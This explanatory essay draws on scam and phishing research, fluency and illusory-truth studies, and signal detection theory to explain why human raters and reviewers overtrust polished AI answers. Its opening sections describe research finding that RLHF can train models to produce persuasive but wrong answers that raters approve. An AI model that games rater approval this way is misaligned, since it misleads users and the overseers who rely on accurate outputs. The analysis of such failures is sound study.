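# Fraud psychology and human overtrust in fluent AI outputs

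## How people judge AI outputs, and why research on scams bears on it

People who judge AI outputs often cannot check everything, so they rely on how an answer reads and who seems to back it. Scam targets judge messages in much the same way, and psychologists have studied how this misleads them.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. A worker paid to compare answers sees two. The first says in three plain sentences that ibuprofen can blunt the drug's effect and, with regular use, harm the kidneys, so the user should ask a pharmacist. The second has headings, a confident opening, a paragraph on how each drug works and the name of a guideline, but it wrongly concludes that the combination is fine. The worker is not a pharmacist and has five minutes to read both answers, look up perhaps one claim and record a preference.

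### Raters and reviewers

The worker in this example is a rater, a person who scores or compares AI outputs, often to produce training data. Developers use such comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Raters first judge a batch of outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. They use a formula that turns many comparisons into a score for any single output. Finally, they adjust the AI model so that its outputs earn higher scores. Developers use a reward model because paying a person to judge every output during training would cost too much.

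*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts that approval. Developers want correctness, but they train the chatbot on predicted approval. If enough raters pick the polished answer about ibuprofen, and others like it, the reward model will tend to score polish highly, and the next version of the chatbot will probably give more polished answers.

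Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. In an earlier article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) uses leaked documents to describe what some of these contractors do. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies. An instruction guide describes an excellent reply as helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. A contractor who gives the clearer and warmer reply a higher rating is therefore following the instructions. This is a problem when that reply is wrong, because its error is harder to notice than its style.

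A reviewer, unlike a rater, approves, corrects or rejects an AI output before someone uses it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring and intervening. In one of its examples, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, and a radiologist decides whether the marks are right and overrides the tool if not. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of this kind for high-risk systems. A reviewer's mistake reaches one patient or customer directly, whereas a rater's mistake enters the training data and may affect every later user a little.

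### Why they cannot check everything

The plainest reason is time pressure. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had as little as three minutes per response. A later Guardian report by Varsha Bansal, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a Google rater whose timer dropped from 30 minutes to 15, for responses of about 500 words each.

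Wen and colleagues tested people under limits like these. They gave 35 experienced readers a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The readers had three minutes to decide and were paid double for a correct answer. In the programming half of the study, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Even when the outputs came from models before RLHF, the readers erred on 41 to 43 percent of questions, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The students misjudged 31 percent of programs. The passage contained the correct answer to each reading question, and people without a time limit had already agreed on it. Three minutes is near the short end of what raters get in practice, so these error rates may not hold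 for a rater who has fifteen.

More time would not always help, because the ibuprofen rater also lacks knowledge of pharmacology. Some faults have no agreed test. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can detect an unfair output without first choosing a standard of fairness. Generative systems also produce work far faster than people can check it. A reviewer who redid every piece from scratch would catch more errors, but then there would be little reason to have the AI system.

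### Cues and content

Raters and reviewers rely on cues, which are surface features of a message or its source that people use as signs of whether it is true or safe. To judge the content, they would have to ask whether what the message asserts is true. Gaube and colleagues draw on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge never sees the thing being judged directly, only cues that are related to it with varying strength. A judgment can go wrong because the cues are poor, or because the judge misses a good one or gives a bad one too much weight.

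Readers trust most cues because they are usually right. Someone who writes clearly about drug interactions, names a guideline and does not hedge has usually studied the subject, because it is hard to write that way without the knowledge. A language model can write that way with or without the knowledge, so the cues become less reliable signs that a text is true, but readers still rely on them as much as before.

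Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study a newer cue of this sort, the procedural trace. This is an account, attached to an AI output, of the steps the model supposedly took, such as reading the criteria, comparing the options and checking the result. The account need not match anything the model did. The researchers wrote the traces for their experiment from a template, and some included a line about rechecking and confirming the requirement that the recommendation broke.

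Psychologists distinguish heuristic processing, which is judging from cues by rules of thumb, from systematic processing, which is working through the content more slowly. Research on phishing uses the same terms. Nobody could get through a day's email, or a shift of rating tasks, by examining every claim, and people commonly use a quick impression to decide which items to examine carefully. Polished errors cause harm at this step because they give the reader no reason to slow down. Wen and colleagues report that earlier studies found people approving flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

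### What a scam has in common with a wrong answer

A scam, or fraud, is deliberate deception meant to get money or information from someone. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026) splits the scammer's work into two tasks. The scammer has to make the target believe a story, and then get them to act on it by sending money, clicking a link or handing over a password. Phishing is a type of scam in which the scammer poses as a trustworthy organisation online, usually by email, to get confidential information.

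Someone reading a phishing email is in roughly the same position as someone rating an AI output. Both have little time and cannot tell from the text alone whether it is true. The text does contain cues that usually accompany honesty, but a dishonest sender can copy them. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, note that an official-looking web domain makes people more trusting, and that spelling and grammar mistakes make them more suspicious. Good spelling is a fair sign that an email comes from a real bank, but it stops being one when scammers use spellcheckers.

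The main difference is that a scammer intends to deceive, while an AI model can mislead without intending to. A wrong answer can become persuasive because raters approved of similar answers, even if nobody wanted that result. This difference limits the comparison, as does the state of fraud research, which Hanoch and colleagues describe as only just emerging. But readers face a similar enough problem in both cases that the same measurements apply.

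### Measuring a judge

Those measurements come from signal detection theory, a method for scoring anyone who has to tell bad items from good ones. Rejecting a bad item is a hit, accepting a bad item is a miss, and rejecting a good item is a false alarm.

Answers can be placed on a line by how they look to a judge, from "looks fine" on the left to "looks wrong" on the right. Sound answers form a hump towards the left and faulty answers form a hump towards the right. The humps overlap because some faulty answers look fine and some sound ones look odd. The distance between the two peaks is the judge's sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well the judge tells faulty answers from sound ones. The judge also sets a mark on the line and rejects every answer to the right of it. The position of this mark is the criterion, or how much suspicion the judge needs before rejecting an answer. Polishing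 a faulty answer moves it left, in among the sound ones, where no criterion can separate them cleanly.

The table shows three imaginary reviewers, each judging 100 faulty and 100 sound answers. All three have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2, and differ only in where they set the threshold for calling an answer faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers rejected (hits) | Faulty answers accepted (misses) | Sound answers rejected (false alarms) | Correct decisions out of 200 |
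|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 50 | 2 | 148 |
| Middling | 84 | 16 | 16 | 168 |
| Suspicious | 98 | 2 | 50 | 148 |

The trusting reviewer accepts half of all the errors and the suspicious reviewer rejects half of the good work, but they are equally accurate, so a manager who looked only at accuracy could not tell them apart. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions for the same problem, because the usual scores for accuracy and for agreement with the AI do not reveal a shift in the criterion.

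Chen and colleagues found such a shift in an experiment in which five AI models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The judges could always see the review that exposed the error. Detailed procedural traces did not make them miss more errors, as had been feared. They caught 99.3 percent with no trace and 100 percent with the most detailed one. But the traces changed how some models treated correct recommendations. The most affected model wrongly rejected 58 percent of them without a trace and 96 percent with the most detailed one. It had clearly become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, yet it would have looked flawless if only caught errors were counted. Two of the five models hardly reacted, and the experiment does not show how people would respond to the same traces.

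Fraud researchers already score people this way. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, asked 182 adults to rate 20 phishing and 20 safe emails for suspiciousness, and measured how well each person told the two apart. They also sent the same people 60 simulated phishing emails at home over 30 days, without warning, and recorded who opened them, clicked or entered information. People who were worse at telling the emails apart in the test were more likely to fall for the ones sent to their homes. But the correlation was only −0.21, so the test score accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in how people behaved at home and is a weak guide to what any one person will do.

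Kleitman and colleagues gave 150 students a similar 40-email task and counted missed phishing emails separately from genuine emails that the students trashed. Each kind of error was a distinct and consistent tendency. The students could also seek more information instead of keeping or trashing an email, an option that a rater on a short timer may not have in practice.

### Overtrust and justified trust

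Overtrust means accepting an output more readily than its reliability warrants, so the same readiness can be sensible for one kind of question and reckless for another. Someone can reasonably accept a model's unit conversions without checking them if they have nearly always been right. That person may well be overtrusting the model if they also accept its answers about drug interactions without knowing how often those are right.

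Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with a system's advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance, on the definition they favour, requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. A good record is not enough to meet this standard, because a person who accepts everything from a system that is right 98 times in 100 will be right just as often without judging any of the advice. Most of the evidence on who meets the standard comes from novices, who were tested in 20 of the 22 experiments in their review.

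Leaning towards accepting AI advice can be reasonable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with signal detection and finds that a neutral criterion, which favours neither acceptance nor rejection, works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Accepting more of the AI's advice helps when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is.

Raters can also overtrust an answer because they cannot tell good answers from bad ones, or because they accept answers despite having doubts. One rater sees no difference between the two ibuprofen answers and picks the polished one. Another notices that the polished answer has no warning about the kidneys and slightly doubts it, but passes it anyway. A reminder to be more suspicious might be enough for the second rater. It would do little for the first except make them reject more good answers along with the bad.

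## What makes people comply with scams

Scam targets also act against their own doubts. In *Call to Claim your Prize* (2018), Wood, Liu and colleagues showed 211 American adults a letter announcing a prize. In response, 61 percent wrote that it might be a scam, yet 49 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to call the number on it, so at least a tenth of the group must have said both. Psychologists call it compliance when someone takes the step a scammer wants. Explaining compliance requires more than explaining why people believe false things.

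*The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* reviews what psychologists know about compliance. There are few experiments, and surveys depend on victims admitting what happened, but close to 90 percent never report it to the police, a bank or a similar organization. Norris, Brookes and Dowell (2019) found in *The Psychology of Internet Fraud Victimisation* that fraud researchers often mention psychological explanations but make limited use of established theories and methods.

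### Two routes to persuasion

One of the most influential explanations is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986 as a general theory of how attitudes change. People take the model's central route when they elaborate, which means thinking about the arguments in a message and connecting them with what they already know. They take the peripheral route when they rely on simple cues, such as the sender's apparent authority, the attractiveness of the offer or their own mood. The routes resemble systematic and heuristic processing, but Petty and Cacioppo treat them as two ends of a scale rather than separate modes of thought. Distraction, time pressure and strong emotion push people towards the peripheral end.

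Hanoch and colleagues describe the case of Daniel, a 46-year-old dentist who was driving when his phone showed a call from the local police. The caller said he had missed jury duty, officers were on their way to arrest him, and he could settle the matter with $400 in Apple gift cards. Daniel had in fact forgotten a jury summons. He bought the cards, read out the codes, and was queuing to buy another $400 worth when a shop assistant stopped him. Courts do not collect fines in gift cards, and Daniel might well have realized that if he had not been frightened and in a hurry.

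The model fits Daniel's case well, but almost any successful scam can look like peripheral processing in hindsight. A test of the model has to measure how people processed the message and then see who fell for it. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, found 17 studies of how people process online scams. These consistently linked heuristic processing to falling for a scam, but only three supplied data on the link. In one of the three, heuristic processing roughly doubled the chance of falling for phishing by email or on Facebook.

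### Scams as errors of judgement

Psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote *The psychology of scams* (2009) for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. They treated responding to a scam as an ordinary error of judgement. Nobody can compare every option before every purchase, so people use rules of thumb that are usually good enough but leave a small risk of falling for a scam. Some errors have motivational sources, such as greed, fear or the wish to stay consistent with an earlier choice. Others are cognitive, such as deferring to authority or trusting one's own knowledge too much.

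The team interviewed victims, analysed the wording of hundreds of real scam mailings, sent questionnaires to the public and posted mock scams. Appeals to trust and authority, and what the researchers call visceral triggers, turned up most consistently in both the mailings and the interviews. A visceral trigger arouses a basic want or fear, for example by offering a huge prize or a cure for chronic pain.

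In the questionnaires, victims reported putting more mental effort into the scam than non-victims did, the opposite of what a simple reading of the elaboration likelihood model would suggest. The researchers' explanation is that many non-victims throw such letters away at a glance, while victims get drawn in. People can also think hard about the wrong question, such as how to claim a lottery prize rather than whether the lottery exists. The result is not strong, because it relies on people's memories and on only about three dozen victims and near victims among some 220 respondents.

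The interviews show that people can suspect a scam and still pay. One man asked his supposed lottery agents why he had to pay to collect his winnings. His sons showed him evidence that it was a known scam, and the Spanish Embassy told him the same. He still made two more payments and lost over £5,000 in all. Other victims said they had known something was wrong but saw the payment as a long-odds bet. Better detection alone would not have protected these people, because they had already partly recognized the scam.

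### From a plausible offer to a lost payment

In *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion*, Modic and Lea divide compliance into three stages. The target finds the offer plausible, responds to it, for instance by giving personal information, and then loses money. They asked 249 Exeter students about 14 kinds of fraud, from fake concert tickets to pyramid schemes. For each kind, the students said whether people would be likely to respond, whether they had ever given information to someone running such a scheme, and whether they had lost money to one. The students also filled in a questionnaire about how open they were to persuasion.

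Susceptibility to social influence, self-control and a need for consistency all helped to predict how much the students had complied with scams over their lives. Deference to authority did not, though it did in a second study that had new participants and covered a three-year period. The measure of plausibility is also indirect. To spare respondents embarrassment, Modic and Lea asked what other people would do, so the answers may show what students think of the public more than what they would believe themselves.

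The stages still matter because a cue may work at one and not at another, as Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) argue in *We will make you like our research*. A survey by the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body, fits this idea. Lonely people were more likely to respond to "opportunity-based" scams, such as get-rich-quick offers, and people who had already heard of the particular scam were less likely to. Losing money was associated with other factors, including believing that the organisation seemed official and choosing not to discuss the offer with anyone.

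In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) observed how people responded to a mock scam instead of asking them to recall past behaviour. The researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 older people around Chicago by post, telephone and, where possible, email. The participants, whose average age was 86, belonged to a long-running study of ageing but did not know that the contact was part of it. A live agent told them about suspicious activity on a file connected with their Social Security and Medicare benefits and asked them to confirm details.

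Just over two thirds of the group never answered or rang back. Of the 203 who did, 97 were sceptical and 106, about half, went along with the agent, whose agency does not exist. Those 106 made up 16.4 percent of the whole group. Hanoch and colleagues say they all provided private information, but in fact about 12 percent of the group gave personal information, and nearly 5 percent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

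Many of the people who never answered were safe only because the scam did not reach them. Fourteen percent of those who never answered had dementia, the same share as among those who went along with the scam, compared with 4 percent of the sceptics.

### Experiments with prize letters

Wood and colleagues modelled their letter on 25 real ones from the postal inspector in Los Angeles and varied two lines. To suggest authority, some letters said the recipient's details came from Target, Costco and Walmart, while others mentioned only an unnamed vendor. To suggest scarcity, some set a deadline, while others urged a prompt reply. People's willingness to call did not differ reliably overall across the four combinations. The letter version accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in willingness. Taken alone, people's ratings of the offer's benefits accounted for 41 percent, and their ratings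 of its risks for 28 percent.

One comparison did favour authority. Among letters with a deadline, willingness was nearly one point higher on a seven-point scale with the shop names, after adjustment for other factors. A single contrast is weak evidence when the overall test found no effect, but it is a reason not to treat the null result as final. The risk and benefit ratings also need caution, because people gave them after saying whether they would ring, and some may have been justifying that answer.

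In a second experiment, 291 people each saw a letter with no activation fee, a $5 fee or a $100 fee. Average willingness fell from 3.2 with no fee to 2.5 with the $5 fee and 2.4 with the $100 fee, with no detectable difference between the two fees. Across all three versions, about a quarter of participants were at least somewhat willing to ring.

The style of a letter seems to matter little too. In *Consumers’ response to mass market scam solicitations*, Klapatch, Hanoch and colleagues sorted 215 real letters into four types, including cold, businesslike ones and highly emotional ones that repeatedly mentioned the prize. Compliance did not differ significantly between the types, but perceived risks and benefits again predicted it.

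These were stated intentions about a letter that people knew was part of a study. The Exeter team got closer to real conditions by posting 10,000 mock prize-draw letters in eight versions, which varied the size of the prize, the official-looking marks and the emotional triggers. Half of the recipients first saw an invitation to take part in research, while the other half first saw the apparent scam and found the explanation only when they opened it. The researchers then counted the returned questionnaires, of which 947 were usable.

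Neither official marks nor a bigger prize reliably changed the return rate. The letter with a modest prize and no official marks or emotional trigger got the most replies, though its lead could be chance. In the questionnaires, people who knew from the start that it was research reported more interest when the prize was large. Among people who saw the scam before learning it was research, prize size had no overall effect, and interest was highest when the letter had both official marks and an emotional trigger, or neither. People may therefore be poor judges of which features would sway them, which is a problem for studies that rely on asking them.

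*Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money?* (Fischer, Lea and Evans, 2013) reports what appears to be the same mailing, along with interviews and another questionnaire study. People who had complied with scams before said they relied more on signs of official authority than others did. They also reacted more strongly to very large prizes and to the thought of winning, and were more self-confident. Hanoch and colleagues list this work among experiments in which 15 to 25 percent of people complied. But the mailing's figure of roughly 15 percent is the share of respondents who said they had ever responded to a scam, so it does not measure how well the mock letter worked.

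Wood, Yu and the Exeter team all tested people without including any genuine letters or calls, so their results do not show whether people who rejected the scams were skilled at spotting them or habitually turned everything down.

### Why authority seems to fail in experiments

Adding authority to a prize letter had little effect, but impersonations of government agencies, companies and banks are among the most common and successful scams, according to US Federal Trade Commission data cited by Hanoch and colleagues. Yu and colleagues report that 40 percent of the 8,402 complaints to a US Senate fraud hotline for older people between 2015 and 2020 concerned government impostors. In an earlier Office of Fair Trading survey, 32 percent of people who had fallen for a scam blamed its legitimate and professional appearance. One of the Exeter interviewees dismissed before-and-after photographs in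 advertisements for miracle cures, but was willing to try a product with a letter from a "Dr So-and-So of Stockholm University".

Several explanations could reconcile the two sets of findings, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters used too weak a cue. | A bolder claim of authority would raise compliance. | Wood and colleagues suggest this about their single line. The Exeter team used visible official marks and still saw no rise in returns. |
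| A shop has the wrong kind of authority. | A tax office would get more compliance than a shop with the same request, especially with a threat. | Complaints about impostors fit. Yu and colleagues did not vary who was calling. |
| The letter already seemed legitimate. | Authority would matter once experimenters removed other signs of legitimacy. | Wood and colleagues suspect that a university study lent their letter some authority. |
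| Authority works at another stage. | It would make an offer more plausible, or keep people paying, without affecting a free first call. | In the FINRA Foundation survey, seeming official went with losing money. |
| Impostor scams are common but not especially effective. | They would succeed no more often per attempt than other scams. | Complaints do not reveal how many attempts failed. |

Impostor scams may be common without being especially effective. The Exeter researchers note that scammers copy legitimate marketing and one another, so a technique can spread without anyone knowing whether it works. Complaint totals don't show how often a scam succeeds, since thousands of hotline complaints about fake tax officials could reflect one success in fifty calls or one in fifty thousand.

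This is probably not the whole story, though. Daniel had a reason to pay because the caller claimed to be a police officer. Without that claim, the caller would have been a stranger asking for gift cards. In a prize letter, the money is the attraction, and a line about Target adds little. Authority therefore most likely matters when the request depends on it, particularly when the supposed authority can punish. None of these experiments tested this by comparing calls that differed only in whether the caller claimed to be from a government agency or a private company.

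Phishing research has tested a wider range of cues, many of them from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's list of persuasion principles: reciprocity, social proof (following what others do), commitment, authority, liking and scarcity. Oliveira and colleagues (2017) secretly sent 100 younger and 58 older internet users a simulated phishing email every day for 21 days, using principles of this kind. Forty-three percent of the users fell for the emails. How well each principle worked depended on the email's subject and the reader's age. Authority, or any other cue, is therefore unlikely to have one fixed strength that carries over from prize letters to phone calls. Clicking a link is also an early stage of compliance, well before losing money.

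### Who complies

Researchers have found few traits that reliably predict who falls for scams. Age is the best-studied trait. In surveys, people between 35 and 54 often report the most fraud, and older adults report less than younger ones. But in records that investigators seized from mail-fraud businesses, the odds that a victim responded to another scam rose with age. Older people may be less likely to notice that they were defrauded or to admit it, which could explain the difference. They also lose more each time. In American complaints from 2024, the median loss was $1,450 for people aged 80 and over, compared with $450 to $500 for people aged 20 to 59.

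The evidence on education is also mixed. More educated people were less willing to answer the prize letters in Wood and colleagues' experiments, but education made no difference in Yu and colleagues' study. A survey across Europe found more fraud victims among the better educated, as did several other surveys that Hanoch and colleagues review. The type of scam could explain part of this, because investment fraud tends to affect people who have money to invest.

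The evidence that financial literacy protects people from scams is weak. Wei and colleagues found that financially literate people in a Chinese household survey were better at detecting fraud. Du and Chen used the same data to study who had become a victim, and found more victims at both ends of the literacy scale than in the middle. Among more than 6,000 Spaniards, those with higher literacy came across more fraudulent offers and were no better protected from them.

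Overconfidence is a more consistent risk factor. Hanoch and colleagues cite one study in which older Americans who were overconfident about their financial knowledge were more susceptible to scams, and another in which highly confident older adults were more likely to believe deceptive telemarketing pitches. Overconfidence could also explain why education protects so little. In research on misinformation, better-educated people were more confident that they could spot false claims but no better at doing so. The Exeter interviews suggested that experience offers little protection either, since people who played legitimate lotteries and prize draws seemed more likely to fall for fake ones.

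Some people overestimate their ability to handle a scammer, whether or not they believe the offer. One participant in a prize-letter study thought the risk was low because "they don't have any information unless you give it to them". This person expected to be able to ring, listen and hang up without being talked into anything. But the evidence linking overconfidence to vulnerability is correlational and mixed. Fischer and colleagues found that self-confidence predicted greater vulnerability, while a belief in one's own superiority was associated with lower vulnerability. There may be several kinds of overconfidence, and perhaps only some are dangerous.

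Poor self-control and impulsiveness also recur as risk factors, with some exceptions. The clearest difference in the Exeter mailing was that people who had responded to a scam before were more interested in every version of the letter than people who had not. Yet people who went along with Yu and colleagues' fake agency were no more likely than others to report past fraud, perhaps because some victims never find out.

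A person's circumstances at the time of a scam may matter more than their traits. Victims of gift-card scams told interviewers that the scammer called while they were busy at work, waking up or rushing to an appointment. Stanley and Smith, in a commentary quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, urge researchers to study how people, settings and technology combine to create "exploitable moments" instead of relying on fixed profiles of people at risk.

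### Which cues have experiments behind them

Upfront fees reduce compliance, and the causal evidence for this is clearer than for any other feature in these studies. Wood and colleagues randomly assigned people to the fees, so the fees probably caused the drop, at least in what people said they would do. The evidence on large prizes is weaker, because prize size changed stated interest only among people who knew they were taking part in research. The prize-letter experiments also tested shop names and official marks as signs of authority, and neither had a reliable effect. They did not test the authority of a police force or a tax office.

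The evidence that scarcity influences people is stronger for ordinary marketing than for fraud. The Exeter report describes experiments in which people found biscuits, art prints and wine more desirable when they seemed scarce. The deadline in Wood and colleagues' letter had no such effect, although a closing date for a hypothetical prize puts much less pressure on people than a phone call from someone posing as a police officer.

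Strong emotion is central to most theories of scams, including the elaboration likelihood model, but Hanoch and colleagues know of only a handful of studies that directly induced it in participants. Changing the emotional tone of a letter is a poor substitute, because readers can recognise that a letter is exciting without feeling excited themselves.

The evidence that small early commitments, secrecy and slowly built rapport make people comply comes mainly from victims' accounts and from what scammers write. Oak and Shafiq, for example, worked out the stages of cryptocurrency romance scams from interviews with 26 victims. Researchers could not ethically test these tactics by courting someone for months and then taking their savings. Interviews with victims are good evidence of how a scam unfolds and how it felt, but much weaker evidence of which parts made them comply, because they leave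 out people who saw the same official crest or friendly message and walked away.

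## Fluency and repetition: when easy reading passes for truth

The effect of reading ease is simpler to test than the tactics of a romance scam, because psychologists can change how easy a sentence is to read without changing what it asserts. They have found that people are slightly more likely to call a statement true when it is easy to read, and that having encountered it before has a larger effect. Both effects matter for AI because language models write nearly everything, including their mistakes, in prose that is easy to read.

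### From easy reading to belief

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to read and understand. Schwarz and colleagues (2020) separate perceptual fluency, the ease of making out the words, from the ease of grasping what they mean. Clear type and strong contrast improve the first, while common vocabulary and simple sentences improve the second. Language models mostly make meaning easier to grasp, whereas some of the cleanest experiments changed only how the words looked.

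When a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" is easy to read, the reader gets a faint feeling that all is well. The feeling could come from clear print, plain grammar or having seen the sentence before, and the reader usually can't tell which. If they can recall nothing about Osorno but have to judge whether the statement is true, they rely on the feeling. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, calls such feelings metacognitive experiences, meaning experiences of one's own thinking. Most people roughly assume that true and familiar things come easily to mind, so they treat ease as a sign of truth, which is a mistake when the ease came from the font.

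Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether legibility alone affects how true a statement seems. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, half naming well-known cities and half naming obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the less legible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly legible ones significantly more often than chance. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects judgments of truth even when readers have not seen the statement before.

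The effect of legibility was small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.13. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At that size, the average score for legible statements would be higher than about 55 percent of the scores for less legible ones. Legibility alone would rarely overturn a judgment that someone had other grounds for.

Ease of reading also affects how people judge what a text describes. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people who read exercise instructions in a plain font expected the exercise to take less time than people who read the same instructions in an ornate font. *Make It Short and Easy* reports that people trusted online users with simpler usernames more, an effect beyond that of the users' actual reputations. A scammer has to earn or fake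 a reputation but can simply pick an easy username, although some scammers write badly on purpose.

### Repetition

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements that few of them were likely to know about, on subjects such as politics, sport and the arts. The students did this three times at two-week intervals, with only some of the statements repeated each time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

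*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies of the effect. The effect size (d) was 0.39 between people's first and second ratings of the same statement, and 0.50 between repeated and new statements. A d of 0.50 means the average repeated statement was rated above about 69 percent of new ones. Both effects are at least three times as large as the one Reber and Schwarz found for legibility.

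Repetition may have a stronger effect because it gives people a reason to believe a claim as well as a feeling of ease. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (Unkelbach and Stahl, 2009) separates the two. People may recall having met the claim and count that as support for it, through a controlled process. Repetition also automatically makes the claim easier to process.

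*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* applies a diffusion model to response times to work out when repetition influences a judgment. The model treats a decision as evidence building up until there is enough for an answer. People read repeated items faster and leaned towards answering "true". They also seemed to gather evidence for that answer faster, but only when the analysis counted reading time as part of the decision.

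In signal detection terms, the lean towards "true" is a shift in the criterion, meaning that people become readier to accept any statement they have seen before. Hasher and colleagues' results fit this, since ratings of true and false statements rose together. Experimenters usually repeat true and false statements equally often, but outside experiments a popular misconception can circulate far more widely than its correction, so repetition favours the misconception.

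A chatbot can state a wrong conclusion in its opening line, then repeat it under a heading and again in a summary. A rater who compares many answers to the same prompt may see the same error in most of them. It is uncertain how much this repetition makes the error more believable, because most experiments have used trivia statements repeated word for word within one session.

Developers probably couldn't solve the problem by hiring people who are immune to the effect of repetition. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes research in which people were prone to the effect whatever their cognitive profile. People who showed a large effect in one test often did not show one when researchers tested them again.

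### When people know better

The reader of the Osorno statement relied on ease only after memory failed, but repetition can also sway people who know the correct answer. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating claims such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" raised belief in them, whether or not people knew the relevant facts.

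Fazio and colleagues then compared two accounts of how this happens. In one, people search their memory first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the other, they accept a statement that feels easy and search their memory only if it doesn't. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that the statement feels easy enough to accept, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the chance of wrongly answering "true" is:

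- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert judging a false claim has an 80 percent chance of knowing the answer, and a 50 percent chance of guessing "true" when neither knowledge nor ease of reading decides the judgment. Repetition raises the chance that the expert relies on ease of reading from 20 to 30 percent. If knowledge comes first, the expert's error rate rises from 12 to 13 percent. If ease comes first, it rises from 28 to 37 percent. The order therefore matters to anyone who relies on expert reviewers, and Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the ease-first account better.

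*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion. The original knowledge-first model had too many parameters to estimate from the data, and it assumed that people retrieve the relevant fact equally often for true and false statements. Under a revised model, seven earlier datasets no longer clearly favoured either account.

Two new experiments then supported the idea that people draw on knowledge first. In one, 198 people read 60 statements and later judged 120, half of which they had already seen. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (d = 0.37), a smaller effect on plausible falsehoods (0.25) and the smallest on absurd ones (0.17). In the other, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, before a claim about which aircraft has no engine, students given a useful hint read that helicopters require fuel and gliders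 do not. Useful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

So knowledge prevents many errors, but repetition can still influence people who have it. Knowledge protected people best against absurd claims, and the wrong answer about ibuprofen is not absurd. A pharmacist reviewing it would probably catch the error, though less reliably after reading the same claim in several other answers. It may help to read as a fact-checker would, which Warren reports as a defence against the effect. A reader who does this consults what they know before ease of reading leads them to accept the claim.

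### A link that people learn

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people use ease like any other cue, according to how well it has predicted truth in their experience. He put participants through a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false. Afterwards the usual effect reversed, and they judged easy statements less likely to be true. This reversal would be hard to explain if people always took ease as a sign of truth.

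Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) credit Reber and Schwarz with the first test of the idea that repetition makes statements seem truer by making them easier to process. If it does, retraining people's response to one kind of ease might also help with another. The evidence for this is mixed. People find it harder to unlearn the link between ease and truth when the ease comes from repetition than when it comes from colour contrast. In one experiment that varied both, people who learned to reverse the link with colour contrast did not apply the reversal to repeated statements.

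Readers can't choose to find clear prose difficult, but they can learn to treat its ease as weaker evidence of truth, though only with feedback. Unkelbach's participants had a chance to discover that easy-to-read statements were often false, but a person rating AI answers may never find out whether the one they preferred was right.

### Why good prose used to be informative

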